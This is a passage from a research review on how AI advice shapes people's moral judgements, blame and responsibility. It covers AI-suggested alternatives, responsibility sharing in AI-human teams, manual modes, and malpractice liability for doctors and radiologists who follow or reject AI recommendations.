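Engel and colleagues' experiment shows which way these models would push people's judgements, but not how far, because nobody saw the models' answers before deciding. The human comparison is also imperfect, since visitors to a website about trolley problems may not represent the public. Newer models may lean differently, since *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two of the best-known dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. Millions of people who consult the same model may all move in the same direction, whereas human advisers disagree with one another, so their influence partly cancels out across a population.

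### Telling anchoring, persuasion and deference apart

Most of these experiments show people a verdict from a named source, often with reasons, and measure the total shift in their judgements. To find the cause, researchers would have to separate the effects of the verdict, the source and the reasons. They could ask people to rate acts from 0 (clearly wrong) to 100 (clearly right) before and after a suggestion, and have another group rate the acts twice without one. The three explanations predict different results in such an experiment.

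| Test | Anchoring | Persuasion | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verdict that people have seen drawn at random | Shift | No shift | No shift |
| Reasons alone, with no verdict or source | Little shift | Shift | No shift |
| People learn afterwards that the AI's verdict was random | Shift mostly remains | Shift remains | Shift disappears |
| A new dilemma that turns on the same principle | No shift | Shift | No shift |

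Giving people a random verdict would be the most direct test of anchoring. Schultze and colleagues found that people moved their estimates towards advice they knew was useless, but the experiments on moral advice have not included a comparable group. A shift towards a random verdict could still have a cause other than anchoring, since a random "push" might remind people of the five lives at stake. Researchers could check this by asking participants to list the considerations they had in mind.

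A new dilemma is the best test of persuasion, because people convinced by a principle should apply it to cases the AI never mentioned. Lyu and colleagues could run this test with little change to their design, by letting people discuss ten of the dilemmas with the chatbot and measuring their inclinations only on the other ten.

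## Do AI-supplied alternatives change how much people blame someone?

AI-supplied alternatives can probably change how much people blame someone, but the only direct evidence so far is one conference abstract, in which people blamed an agent more after considering options from a language model than after thinking of their own. The effect is plausible because experiments without AI show that moral attributions depend on which alternatives people have in mind. The cause of the result is much less certain.

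Blaming someone partly means thinking that they could have done otherwise. Kovacevic, Bonalumi and Heintz (2024), in *The importance of epistemic intentions in ascription of responsibility*, give the example of a drowning man. A bystander who doesn't feel like throwing him a buoy seems responsible for his death, but one who looks for a buoy and can't find one doesn't, unless there was another way to save him. Blame also depends on how much the bystander would have had to sacrifice. People usually excuse a bystander who would have had to risk their own life, but not one who would only have got their clothes wet.

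Bertram Malle and colleagues make the same point in their path model of blame, which *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) applies to lawsuits over harm involving AI. In this model, blame for unintended harm depends on whether the agent was obliged and able to prevent it. Observers can't review everything an agent might have done, so they rely on the few possibilities that occur to them. A new possibility may therefore change how much they blame the agent, even if they learn nothing new about what happened.

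### Which possibilities come to mind

In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value* (2021), Morris, Phillips and colleagues asked 202 people to imagine they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. Participants had 30 seconds to choose a dinner, then listed every food they had considered. They typically reported considering two to four foods.

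Participants rated 66% of these foods above the midpoint for how much they liked them in general, but only 49% for that evening. Of the foods they chose, 85% were above the midpoint for that evening. People therefore seem to think first of options that are usually good, and then check whether those options suit the situation.

In another experiment, participants learned that each month was worth between 1 and 12 points, then had to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. The points were irrelevant to this task, but months worth more points still came to mind more often. In the first version, the odds of thinking of a month worth 12 points were about 40% higher than for a month worth 1. Once people had thought of a month, its points made no clear difference to whether they chose it.

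This habit saves time, but people will sometimes miss the best action in unusual circumstances. In a simulation with 1,000 possible actions, Morris and colleagues found that considering between 2 and 12 of them worked best, as long as an action's usual value was an imperfect guide to its value in the situation.

How common something is also affects whether people think of it. Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018), in *What Comes to Mind?*, told 400 people about an imaginary hobby called flubbing. Participants saw how many minutes each of 100 people had flubbed in a week, with a grade for how healthy that amount was. They then gave the first number of minutes that came to mind. The average was 60 minutes if long sessions were healthy and 34 if they were unhealthy. Participants' estimates of the average time differed much less, at 49 and 41 minutes. The model that fitted best multiplied the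 two influences:

chance of coming to mind ∝ how common it is × how good it is

(plus a small constant). A possibility that is very good but rare will therefore seldom occur to people.

*Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility* includes a story about Emily, who has baked a birthday cake for her son's class. One child in the class has a nut allergy, and just before serving the cake, she realises that it contains nuts. A normal alternative is to serve ice cream instead, and a remote one is to discover a nut-free cake in the house. If, for illustration, the ice cream scores 0.5 for how common it is and 0.8 for how good it is, and the nut-free cake scores 0.02 and 0.9, multiplying each pair gives 0.4 and 0.018. The ice cream is then about 22 times as likely to come to mind, although the nut-free cake would be slightly better.

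People also tend to leave out immoral actions when they consider what someone could do. Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, asked people whether various actions were possible. In one of their stories, described in TheScienceBreaker's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, someone's car breaks down on the way to the airport. The half of participants who had only 1.5 seconds to judge each action called immoral actions, such as hijacking a car, impossible more often than the other half did.

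The experiments with Emily's story connect these defaults to moral judgement. When people had about a second and a half to decide whether an action was acceptable, they were more likely to reject improbable and irrational actions than when they had time to reflect. However, none of these studies measured blame. They show which alternatives an observer is likely to start with, but other experiments are needed to test what happens when those alternatives change.

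### Changing the alternatives without AI

*The causal role of counterfactuals in responsibility ascriptions to ignorant agents* (Kovacevic, Kominsky and colleagues, 2025) examined how people assign responsibility to someone who does harm unknowingly. In one story, Rose parks in a space reserved for people with disabilities, and a man who can't find anywhere to park misses his weekly therapy. The researchers varied whether Rose knew the space was reserved and how easily she could have found out. Depending on the version, someone had moved the sign, she would have had to wait for an attendant to return from lunch, she could have read the sign, or she had read it and parked anyway.

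The 284 people in the final sample each read one story and completed the sentence "If only..." in four different ways. They then rated the agent's responsibility on a five-point scale. The table shows the most common kind of first answer.

| What the agent knew | Most common first answer | Share of first answers |
|---|---|---|
| Could not have known | If only the information had been available | 46% |
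| Could have found out with effort | If only the agent had acted differently | 37% |
| Could easily have found out | If only the agent had checked | 86% |
| Knew | If only the agent had acted differently | 81% |

People who first thought of something the agent could have done rated the agent more responsible than people who first thought of the victim or the circumstances. In the researchers' analysis, the first alternative people named accounted for about a quarter of the effect of the agent's knowledge on responsibility ratings. This is weak evidence that the alternatives changed the ratings, because people who already held the agent responsible may have been more likely to think of the agent's actions first.

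A second experiment, with a final sample of 346, therefore assigned the alternatives at random. It used the versions of the stories in which the agent could have found out with effort. In one, Ian could have run to a bus to ask a woman whether some money was hers. Half of the participants completed a sentence about what the agent could have done to find out, such as "If only Ian ran to the bus...". The other half completed one about the victim, such as "If only the woman had checked her pockets...".

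When people considered the victim's actions instead of the agent's, the odds of a higher responsibility rating for the agent fell by about 55% (95% interval about 33% to 70%). For example, if half of the people who considered Ian's actions agreed that he was responsible, about 31% of those who considered the woman's actions would agree. The effect on the victim's responsibility was less clear (*p* = 0.067). In one story, people held the victim equally responsible after either sentence but held the agent more responsible after considering the agent's actions, so people do not divide a fixed amount of responsibility between the two.

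The experiment had no group that judged the story without completing a sentence, so it can't show whether thinking about the agent's actions raised the agent's perceived responsibility, thinking about the victim's actions lowered it, or both. The sentences also stated that the alternative would have prevented the harm, so some participants may have taken them as a hint about who was at fault. Still, *Counterfactual thinking in moral judgment* (Migliore, Curcio and colleagues, 2014) cites similar findings by Nyla Branscombe and colleagues, in which people's condemnation of a crime depended on whether they focused on the assailant's behaviour or the victim's.

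An alternative raises blame less if it would have been hard to carry out. In one of the experiments by Kovacevic, Bonalumi and Heintz, the agent could have discovered the risk either easily or only with considerable time and effort. The odds of a lower responsibility rating were 1.9 times as high when finding out took more effort. In another, people held an agent who had no opportunity to find out less responsible than one who had an opportunity and ignored it. So an alternative is most likely to raise blame if it would have prevented the harm and the agent could have carried it out with reasonable time and effort.

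Imagination can also make people more lenient. *Imaginative Thought* (Byrne, 2026) describes experiments in which people judged acts such as a passenger demanding that a Muslim passenger change seats. They first rated the acts at about 5 to 10 out of 100 for acceptability. They then imagined circumstances that would make the act acceptable, for example that the other passenger had been threatening people. Their ratings rose to about 45 to 50, even when they had only 20 seconds to read about the act and imagine the circumstances. People who only labelled the behaviour, for example as racism, did not change their ratings.

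Byrne interprets this as people changing their moral judgement without learning new facts. But the second question asked people to judge the act given the circumstances they had imagined, so they may have been judging a different act by the same standards. These participants also imagined changes to the agent's situation, whereas a list of alternative actions leaves the situation as it was.

### The test with a language model

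*Human vs. LLM-Generated Possibilities Shape Moral Judgments* (Kirfel, Engelmann and Nussberger, 2025) compared people who considered alternative actions that a language model had generated for an agent with people who generated the alternatives themselves. Those who considered the model's options blamed the agent more. Only the conference abstract is public, and it doesn't give the sample, effect size or materials needed to judge how large or reliable the difference is.

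The researchers attribute the difference to the quality of the options. They argue that people rely on a small set of defaults, while language models draw on huge amounts of text and produce sets of options that are broader and different in kind. This explanation builds directly on the research by Bear, Morris and their colleagues.

However, that research alone does not imply that the model's options will increase blame. The actions that come to mind by default are common and good, and failing to take such an action should already attract plenty of blame. If Emily knowingly serves the cake to the allergic child, observers can already see what she should have done, so adding a remote alternative should make little difference to how much they blame her.

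An unusual option matters more when the ordinary ones are unavailable or no better than what the agent did. Suppose Emily has no ice cream, so she gives cake to every child except the one with a nut allergy, who goes home in tears. An observer who can think of nothing better may excuse her. If a language model suggests asking another parent to bring a nut-free dessert, the observer may then blame Emily for not asking. If Kirfel, Engelmann and Nussberger are right about the cause, AI suggestions should increase blame most in cases like this.

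Whether the additional blame is fair may depend on how long Emily had to think. Given an hour, a careful person in her place might have thought of calling another parent. But if she had two minutes and a room full of hungry children, observers would be blaming her for missing an idea that they had also missed until they read the list. Researchers could examine this by telling some observers how much time she had.

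### Other possible causes

A longer list of alternatives could increase blame even if its options were no different in kind. Suppose each option independently has a 30% chance of striking an observer as something the agent clearly should have done. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, with three options and 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%, with eight. Kirfel, Engelmann and Nussberger describe the models' sets as broader than people's, so this possibility is worth taking seriously.

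The experiments on effort imply that an AI's suggestion should add little blame if people notice it is impractical. But a short list can make an action look easier than it was, which could increase blame. For example, "Ask another parent to bring a dessert" leaves out that Emily would have had to find a phone number and that the parent might have been at work.

In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared human-written alternatives to moral dilemmas with those from three language models. The models' alternatives were generally better, but there was a trade-off between how well constructed an alternative was and how practical it was.

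The effort of generating options may also reduce blame. Someone who struggles to think of an alternative may conclude that the person they are judging would have struggled too. In the study by Migliore and colleagues, 90 people said how someone could have avoided a bad outcome. They took an average of 10.6 seconds for problems with no moral content and 16.2 seconds for dilemmas about directly harming someone. The researchers did not measure blame, so these times show only that the effort varies. If a list from an AI increases blame by removing this effort, a list from another person should increase it as much.

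Finally, the AI label itself may affect blame. People may blame someone more because they trust an AI to list only realistic options, or because they see no excuse for missing something a chatbot could suggest. They might equally blame the person less, if they think an idea must have been hard to find because it took an AI to produce it. An AI label made suggestions more influential in Fan and colleagues' experiment, but the participants were writing proposals, not judging anyone.

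### Controls that would separate them

To separate these causes, an experiment would need several groups that read the same story and rate the agent's blame.

| Comparison | Possible cause it tests |
|---|---|
| People's own options or a list that another participant wrote | Effort of generating options |
| Another participant's list or an AI list of equal length and feasibility | Kind of option |
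| A few of the AI's options or the whole list | Number of options |
| Practical AI options or impractical ones | Feasibility |
| The same list with an AI label or a human label | Trust in the AI label |

For the first comparison, each reader should receive a list that one of the writers produced, so that both groups consider the same options but only the writers have to think of them. For the label comparison, researchers should swap the labels on both human and AI lists to check whether the label's effect depends on the list's contents. Another group should judge the story without considering any options. Otherwise, researchers could confuse an effect of the AI's list with an effect of generating options, which might itself lower blame.

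Suppose average blame on a 100-point scale is 50 among people who write their own options, 54 among those who read another participant's, 57 among those who read a matched list from the AI, and 65 among those who read the AI's full list, all without labels. The AI's full list then raises blame by 15 points compared with people's own options. Four of these points come from not having to write the list and eight from the additional options. The explanation that Kirfel, Engelmann and Nussberger favour would account for only the remaining three.

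To match human and AI options, researchers could have people rate them first. Before the experiments with Emily's story, 240 people rated actions for how improbable, immoral, irrational and abnormal they were. Raters could answer the same questions about human and AI options, plus one about how easily the agent could have carried them out. Researchers should match length and feasibility first and let the other ratings vary, because matching everything would remove the difference between human and AI options that they want to test.

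Choi, Yang and colleagues have done some of this matching. For each of 307 dilemmas, they added two alternatives of about 25 words or fewer to the original two options. One was a compromise, and the other changed the terms of the conflict. People wrote the alternatives for 164 dilemmas and GPT-5 wrote them for 143. Participants chose one of the added alternatives in 60.4% of cases when people had written them and 62.2% when GPT-5 had. This suggests that human and AI alternatives can have similar effects when their number, length and type are similar. But people and GPT-5 wrote alternatives for different dilemmas, and participants chose what to do rather than judging how much to blame someone.

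### More options, not a number to move towards

The shift in blame differs from ordinary anchoring because the AI does not suggest how much blame Emily deserves. Its list of things she could have done contains no blame rating for observers to move towards, so researchers cannot calculate a weight of advice. The AI changes which alternatives observers consider, but they still have to decide what each one implies about Emily.

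The two kinds of influence should also affect blame differently. If an AI rated Emily's blame at 80 out of 100, most people's ratings should move towards 80, whether they would otherwise have been higher or lower. A list can raise or lower blame, depending on its contents. Going by the experiment with Ian, people should blame the agent less after seeing a list of things the victim could have done than after seeing a list of things the agent could have done. Even an accurate list could therefore mislead if it covered only one person's actions, particularly since people tend to neglect options that a list omits.

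An experimenter could give some people an AI's list of alternatives, some an AI's blame rating, some both and some neither. Participants could then judge how easily the agent could have prevented the harm and how much blame the agent deserves. If the list works by making people consider more options, it should change both judgements. The AI's rating alone should mainly change how much people blame the agent, unless they take it as a sign that the agent had good alternatives.

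### Simulated alternatives in court

An AI could also show what would have happened under an alternative, rather than just list it. *When AI meets counterfactuals* (Kirfel, MacCoun and colleagues, 2025) discusses systems that could do this, called counterfactual world simulation models. Such a system would use evidence such as CCTV footage of a road accident to build a detailed 3D reconstruction. It could then change one thing, such as the driver's speed, and rerun the scene to see whether the accident still happened. The paper proposes an ethical framework for these systems but does not test them on jurors.

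A simple calculation shows why the answer may be less certain than a realistic film would make it look. Suppose a driver is travelling at 60 km/h where the limit is 50, and hits a pedestrian who steps out 30 metres ahead. A car's stopping distance is

speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

With a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared and a reaction time of 1 second, a car at 50 km/h stops after 27.7 metres and misses the pedestrian. With a reaction time of 1.2 seconds, it needs 30.4 metres and hits the pedestrian at about 9 km/h. The video may not show when the driver noticed the pedestrian, so changing the assumed reaction time by 0.2 seconds could change whether speeding appears to have caused the accident. In both cases, however, driving at the limit would have prevented a much faster collision, which a simulation that reports only whether the car hits the pedestrian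 would not show.

Kirfel, MacCoun and colleagues ask how to keep reconstructions faithful to the evidence while preventing the simulated alternatives from perpetuating stereotypes. Stereotypes can enter because a simulation has to fill in how people would have behaved. If it assumes that a teenage pedestrian would have run and an elderly one would have waited, it may show different outcomes for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

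Someone also has to choose which alternative to simulate. The prosecution could show the car travelling at 50 km/h, and the defence could show the pedestrian waiting two more seconds before crossing. Both films might be accurate, and the pedestrian might survive in both. The experiment with Ian suggests that jurors who saw only the first film would hold the driver more responsible than jurors who saw only the second. It used written sentences and a five-point scale, so a film's effect on a verdict could be larger or smaller. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* notes that moral blame differs from financial responsibility, so jurors who blame the driver more may not award the pedestrian more money.

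## Who is held responsible when a person acts on an AI's suggestion?

People who act on an AI's suggestion usually keep much of the responsibility for what happens, in their own eyes and in others'. How much depends largely on whether they seem to have had a choice. People who reject an AI's advice that turns out to be right can be blamed more than if they had had no AI.

People can feel more or less responsible than others think they are. A radiologist who overrules an AI may feel that she did her job carefully, while a jury blames her for ignoring a warning. Kirfel, Engelmann and Nussberger found that observers assigned more blame when they saw options from a language model. In the experiments below, the AI is instead involved in the event that people judge.

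### How responsible the person feels

In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone. The drone flew by itself until it met a critical situation, such as bad weather. Participants then had seven seconds to pick an action or reject all the options. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one of the six actions available, depending on the group. After ten flights, participants rated how responsible they, the system and its developer were.

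People with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash than people with two, four or six, and those three groups did not detectably differ from each other. The researchers wanted everyone to experience a crash, so they made every action in the last flight lead to one. People with several actions had no more power to prevent that crash than people with one. They may have felt more responsible because they seemed to have a choice, or because they had made real choices in the earlier flights.

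Everyone could also reject all the actions, but people did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Being able to refuse a single recommendation was evidently not enough to make people feel as responsible as those who could choose between two. Yet the single action was the only restriction that improved accuracy and helped people avoid crashes.

According to the paper's abstract, judgements of the AI and its developer did not change between the groups, but the results section reports a significant difference for the AI system (H = 11.35, p < .01), mainly between the group with one available action and the group with six. The difference was small, as the reported statistics imply that the number of available actions accounted for about 4% of the variation in how people ranked the system's responsibility, compared with about 36% for their own. Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly.

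These ratings reflect people's considered judgements, which can differ from their immediate feeling of control. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) examines people who tell a computer to act for them. They did not report an immediate feeling of agency over the outcome, but they judged that they had caused it if their instructions were meaningful and specific. This result may not carry over to AI suggestions, where the computer suggests and the person acts.

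It is less clear whether people feel less responsible after advice from an AI than after advice from a person. Hüholt's finding that people felt especially free of responsibility after delegating to an AI may not apply to people who only take its advice. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) cites an experiment in which people felt they shared as much responsibility with an AI adviser as with a human one. It also cites a study in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred human advisers to algorithms, perhaps because they expected a person to take more of the blame.

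### How observers divide responsibility

Using an AI reduces the responsibility assigned to a person in some experiments and increases it in others. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) found a reduction. Its 746 participants read about a driver with an AI assistant that was either active or inactive, and rated the driver's and the assistant's responsibility separately from −100 to 100. The assistant only gave information, by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, and participants mostly regarded it as a tool.

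The AI assistant received much more credit when the driver avoided a crash than blame when the car crashed. After a crash, the assistant's responsibility rating was 47 points higher if it had been active, and the driver's was 28 points lower. When the driver avoided a crash, the assistant's rating was 137 points higher if it had been active, and the driver's was 43 points lower.

In a follow-up experiment, 194 people read about a warning system without AI. Longin and colleagues conclude that people do not share responsibility with such a tool. The tool's own responsibility rating supports this, since it was 14 points lower when the tool was active. The driver's rating supports it less well, because it was still 17 points lower with the tool active (95% interval about 6 to 29), which is not clearly different from the 28-point drop with the AI (17 to 38). Some of that drop may therefore come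 from having any kind of warning system.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, seem to have found the opposite. Their four experiments, with 1,801 people, used a story in which a bank employee processed loans with either an AI or a human partner. The team made a mistake, and the story did not say who had caused it. Participants divided responsibility on a slider from 0 (the partner was fully responsible) to 100 (the employee was fully responsible). Some imagined being the employee, and others judged as observers.

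| Mistake | Who judged | Employee's share with an AI partner | Employee's share with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (first experiment) | Employee | 48 | 41 |
| Falsified financial information | Observer | 65 | 51 |
| Filing error | Observer | 65 | 54 |
| Loans too large to repay | Employee | 59 | 48 |
| Discrimination (last experiment) | Observer | 64 | 55 |
| Discrimination (last experiment) | Employee | 56 | 45 |

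The two sets of results are compatible because they involve different comparisons. Longin and colleagues compared a driver helped by an AI with one who was effectively alone, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an employee with an AI partner to one with a human partner. Suppose people give someone who works alone 100% of the responsibility, someone with an AI partner 65% and someone with a human partner 50%. Adding an AI then lowers the person's share from 100% to 65%, while replacing a human partner with an AI raises it from 50% to 65%.

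In the last experiment, observers gave the employee a share about 9 points larger than people who imagined being the employee did. But having an AI partner raised the employee's share by about the same amount from both points of view. The difference between judging oneself and judging someone else therefore does not explain this increase, at least for imagined mistakes.

A slider also cannot show whether people blame the employee more or the partner less. If people would give the employee 60 points of blame in either case, but a human partner 60 and an AI partner 33, the employee's share would be 50% with the human and 65% with the AI, even though the employee was blamed equally. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes research by Joo in which the result depended on how blame was measured. When people saw an AI as more humanlike, they gave the company involved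 a smaller share if they had to divide the blame, but blamed the company as much as before if they rated each party separately.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute their results to autonomy, because participants saw the employee as freer to act than the AI. In the second experiment, perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 44% of the effect. But participants rated autonomy just after responsibility and on similar sliders, so one answer may have influenced the other. The researchers regard an even split of responsibility as correct, since nothing in the story suggested that either partner was more responsible. But participants may reasonably have assumed that a bank expects its employees to check an AI's work.

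Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, avoided the problem with sliders by asking people to rate each party's blame separately, from 0 to 100. In the stories people rated, one party tells a second to make money, and the second does so by hacking bank accounts. Carro and Lagnado varied which party was the AI and which one had the idea of hacking.

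| Who gave the instruction | Whose idea the hacking was | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 87 | 47 |
| Person | AI | 50 | 74 |
| AI | AI | 87 | 57 |
| AI | Person | 94 | 26 |

The third row comes closest to a person acting on an AI's suggestion. People who followed the AI's instruction received only about 7 points less blame than people who had the idea themselves. A person who hacked accounts on an AI's orders received much more blame (87) than an AI that did so on a person's orders (47). Participants may have thought that a person is free to refuse and an AI is not. Hacking is obviously wrong, however, so a person who follows a plausible medical recommendation might receive more sympathy.

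The number of parties in the story also affected how much people blamed the user. When Carro and Lagnado added a careless developer, people blamed the user less, but their judgements of the AI hardly changed. When the researchers instead split the AI into a language model and a tool that carried out its plan, blame for the user fell from 50 to 28 in the version where hacking was the AI's idea. These comparisons are less secure than the others because they use groups recruited for separate experiments. Still, they suggest that leaving the developer out of an account of an accident can increase blame for the user, much as leaving branches out of a fault tree increased the share attributed to the causes still listed.

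### Control that people cannot use

Observers also blame a person more if that person seems to have had control. In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) found that observers blamed a person more for an AI's mistake if the machine had a manual mode, which lets the person take over from the AI. This was true even when the person lacked the time or ability to take over.

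*The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024) describes an experiment in which 136 Norwegians read about a self-driving car in 2035 that was safer than a human driver but swerved into another car. Half read that the car had no manual mode. The other half read that it had one but that the owner had chosen the automatic mode. This second group condemned the owner more and held the manufacturer less liable, though still more liable than the owner. The researchers found the same pattern with a surgical robot, an AI that read X-rays and an AI that picked stocks.

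The owner who could have driven chose well by using the automatic mode, because it was safer, and the crash does not change that. Some of the extra blame may still seem reasonable, because the other owner had no choice of mode. In a further experiment with 454 Americans, a manual mode made people more likely to think that the human had caused the accident and could have prevented it. Both beliefs were associated with more blame. The researchers measured these beliefs rather than assigning them, but the result fits the experiment with Ian, in which people held him more responsible after considering what he could have done.

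Faas and colleagues' participants may have judged themselves similarly, since those with several actions available felt more responsible for a crash that none of the actions could have prevented. A manufacturer could therefore shift some of the blame for accidents onto its customers by adding a control that they have no time to use. Customers might even welcome the control, since most of the 97 Americans in another of Arnestad and colleagues' experiments preferred a car with a manual mode, although it cost 10% more and the automatic mode drove better.

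### Credit and blame for AI-assisted work

Like Longin and colleagues, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) compared someone who used an AI with someone who worked alone, but in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* they found that using the AI did not reduce blame. Their 1,802 participants, from four countries, read about Robin, who skimmed a blog post and then published it. Robin had either written the post or generated it with a language model. The post either helped many people or harmed them with disinformation, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how much credit or blame Robin deserved.

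| Country | Change in credit when Robin used a standard model | Change in blame when Robin used a standard model |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5 | +11.4 |
| United States | −24.7 | +5.5 |
| China | −11.8 | −3.1 |

Robin received significantly less credit in all three countries. The increase in blame was significant only in the United Kingdom. A survey error prevented this comparison in the fourth country, Singapore. When the model had been trained on Robin's own earlier writing, Robin received nearly as much credit as for working alone. Credit and blame probably differed because credit depends on effort and skill, which using a standard model reduces, whereas blame depends on carelessness. Robin was careless in every version, because a quick skim is a poor check of any text.

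In Longin and colleagues' experiment, too, the driver's responsibility fell further after a good outcome than after a bad one. But the driver received less blame with an AI, while Robin did not. Robin chose to let the model write the post and had time to check it, while the driver had only received a warning. Participants also rated only Robin, so they could not blame the model instead. Earp and colleagues collected their data in 2023, when fewer people used language models, and people may now judge Robin differently.

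### Following and ignoring advice

In the experiments so far, people judged imaginary characters at no cost to themselves. Leib and colleagues let 633 Americans spend points worth real money to punish real people. Those people had chosen between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity. Some had first read selfish or generous advice, written by either GPT-4 or a person. Each participant had 70 points and could spend up to 20 on punishment, and each point spent took three from the person punished.

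Participants spent an average of 5.41 points punishing a selfish choice when the person who made it had received no advice. They spent less if the person had followed selfish advice and more if the person had ignored generous advice.

| Advice before the selfish choice | Points spent when the advice came from AI | Points spent when the advice came from a person |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 4.33 | 4.35 |
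| Generous | 6.03 | 6.21 |

Following an AI's advice therefore partly excused the person, as much as following a human's advice did. For selfish advice, the experiment ruled out all but a small difference between the two (95% interval about −0.34 to 0.30 points). Yet when participants divided responsibility between the person and the adviser, they gave the person a larger share if the selfish advice had come from an AI. This resembles Nyilasy and colleagues' result, but here the larger share did not lead to more punishment. Each participant judged every combination of advice and choice, so some may have deliberately treated AI and human advice alike.

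Participants also punished generous people slightly more if those people had ignored selfish advice from a human (2.24 points, compared with 1.92 without advice). This suggests that people dislike it when someone ignores advice, even bad advice. Hanson, Starr and colleagues found a similar penalty in an experiment with 1,326 people who judged humans and robots that had received moral advice. The penalty was largest for robots that ignored a human adviser. In another of their experiments, with 555 people, observers blamed advisers about as much as if the advisers had made the decision themselves.

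### Doctors who accept or reject an AI's recommendation

Legal scholars have worried that doctors who follow an AI's unusual recommendation will be more exposed to lawsuits. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with about 2,000 American adults, who read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a drug or five times as much, and the doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

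In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with American adults, German adults and German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, whereas American courts usually leave the decision to a jury.

| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, later study | German adults | German physicians |
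|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | High | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| High | High | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the influence of the AI's advice. In 2020, American adults rated the doctor 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended that dose, whether the dose was standard or unusual. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by another 0.68 points. A doctor who received an unusual recommendation could therefore have only one of these advantages, and rejecting the recommendation was rated slightly worse than accepting it.

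Tacconelli and colleagues found the same pattern among American adults and describe their results as a replication, but the advantage of agreeing with the AI was only 0.42 points, about a third of its earlier size. This does not establish that attitudes to medical AI have changed, because the two studies recruited people differently and the second excluded a larger share of them. Tacconelli and colleagues also report that all three groups judged accepting and rejecting an unusual recommendation as equally reasonable, meaning that any difference was smaller than half a standard deviation. A difference within that limit could still matter in a close case.

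The stories also gave participants the benefit of hindsight. If the doctor rejected the AI's dose and the patient suffered, the AI's dose looked like a better option that the doctor had turned down. Participants saw no such option when the doctor accepted the dose, because the AI had made the same mistake. The low ratings for doctors who rejected the advice may therefore reflect the better option they turned down more than any special respect for AI. Researchers could test this by having a human colleague recommend the same doses.

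Following an AI is no defence if the person could easily have checked its work. Leib and colleagues describe a lawyer who relied on AI tools and submitted legal documents containing false information. A judge recommended fining the lawyer $15,000.

### Radiologists who miss what an AI found

An AI that gives the right answer can make a doctor's mistake look worse. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed a patient's brain bleed. When the story did not mention AI, 56% of participants sided with the patient. This fell to 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, but rose to nearly 75% when the AI had found it. With the participants divided among five groups, the drop to 50% could easily be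 due to chance, but the rise to nearly 75% is too large for that.

Some increase is reasonable, because the AI's success is evidence that the bleed was visible. This evidence is weaker if the AI often raises false alarms. Suppose 2% of scans contain a bleed, and the AI flags 90% of those scans and 10% of the others. In 1,000 scans, it will flag 18 that contain a bleed and 98 that do not. A radiologist who dismissed every flag would be right 84% of the time, but a jury would see only a case in which the flag was correct.

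When a radiologist and an AI had both missed a bleed, half of the participants acting as jurors sided with the patient. The share fell to a third when participants knew how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan, probably because the figure suggested that such bleeds are easy to miss.

The threat of a lawsuit gives radiologists a reason to accept an AI's flag even when they think it is wrong. Patients may then undergo unnecessary tests, a concern one of the researchers raises in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. In an experiment on advice, accepting the flag out of fear of blame would look like anchoring or trust.

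Changing the order of work may reduce this pressure. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports another experiment, in which 282 participants judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of the jurors found the radiologist at fault if he had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% if he had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. If the groups were about equal in size, the 22-point difference has a 95% interval of about 11 to 33 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

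The 53% is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment when the story did not mention AI, so a second reading may remove most of the extra blame. Jurors may have valued the radiologist's independent first opinion, or they may have thought two readings showed more care than one. A version in which he reads the scan twice after seeing the flag would separate these explanations.

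## What reduces unwanted influence without losing good advice?

Several remedies make people accept fewer of an AI's wrong suggestions, but most also make them accept fewer right ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting wrong advice *over-reliance* and rejecting right advice *under-reliance*. A remedy that reduces over-reliance only by increasing under-reliance makes people more sceptical without helping them tell good advice from bad.

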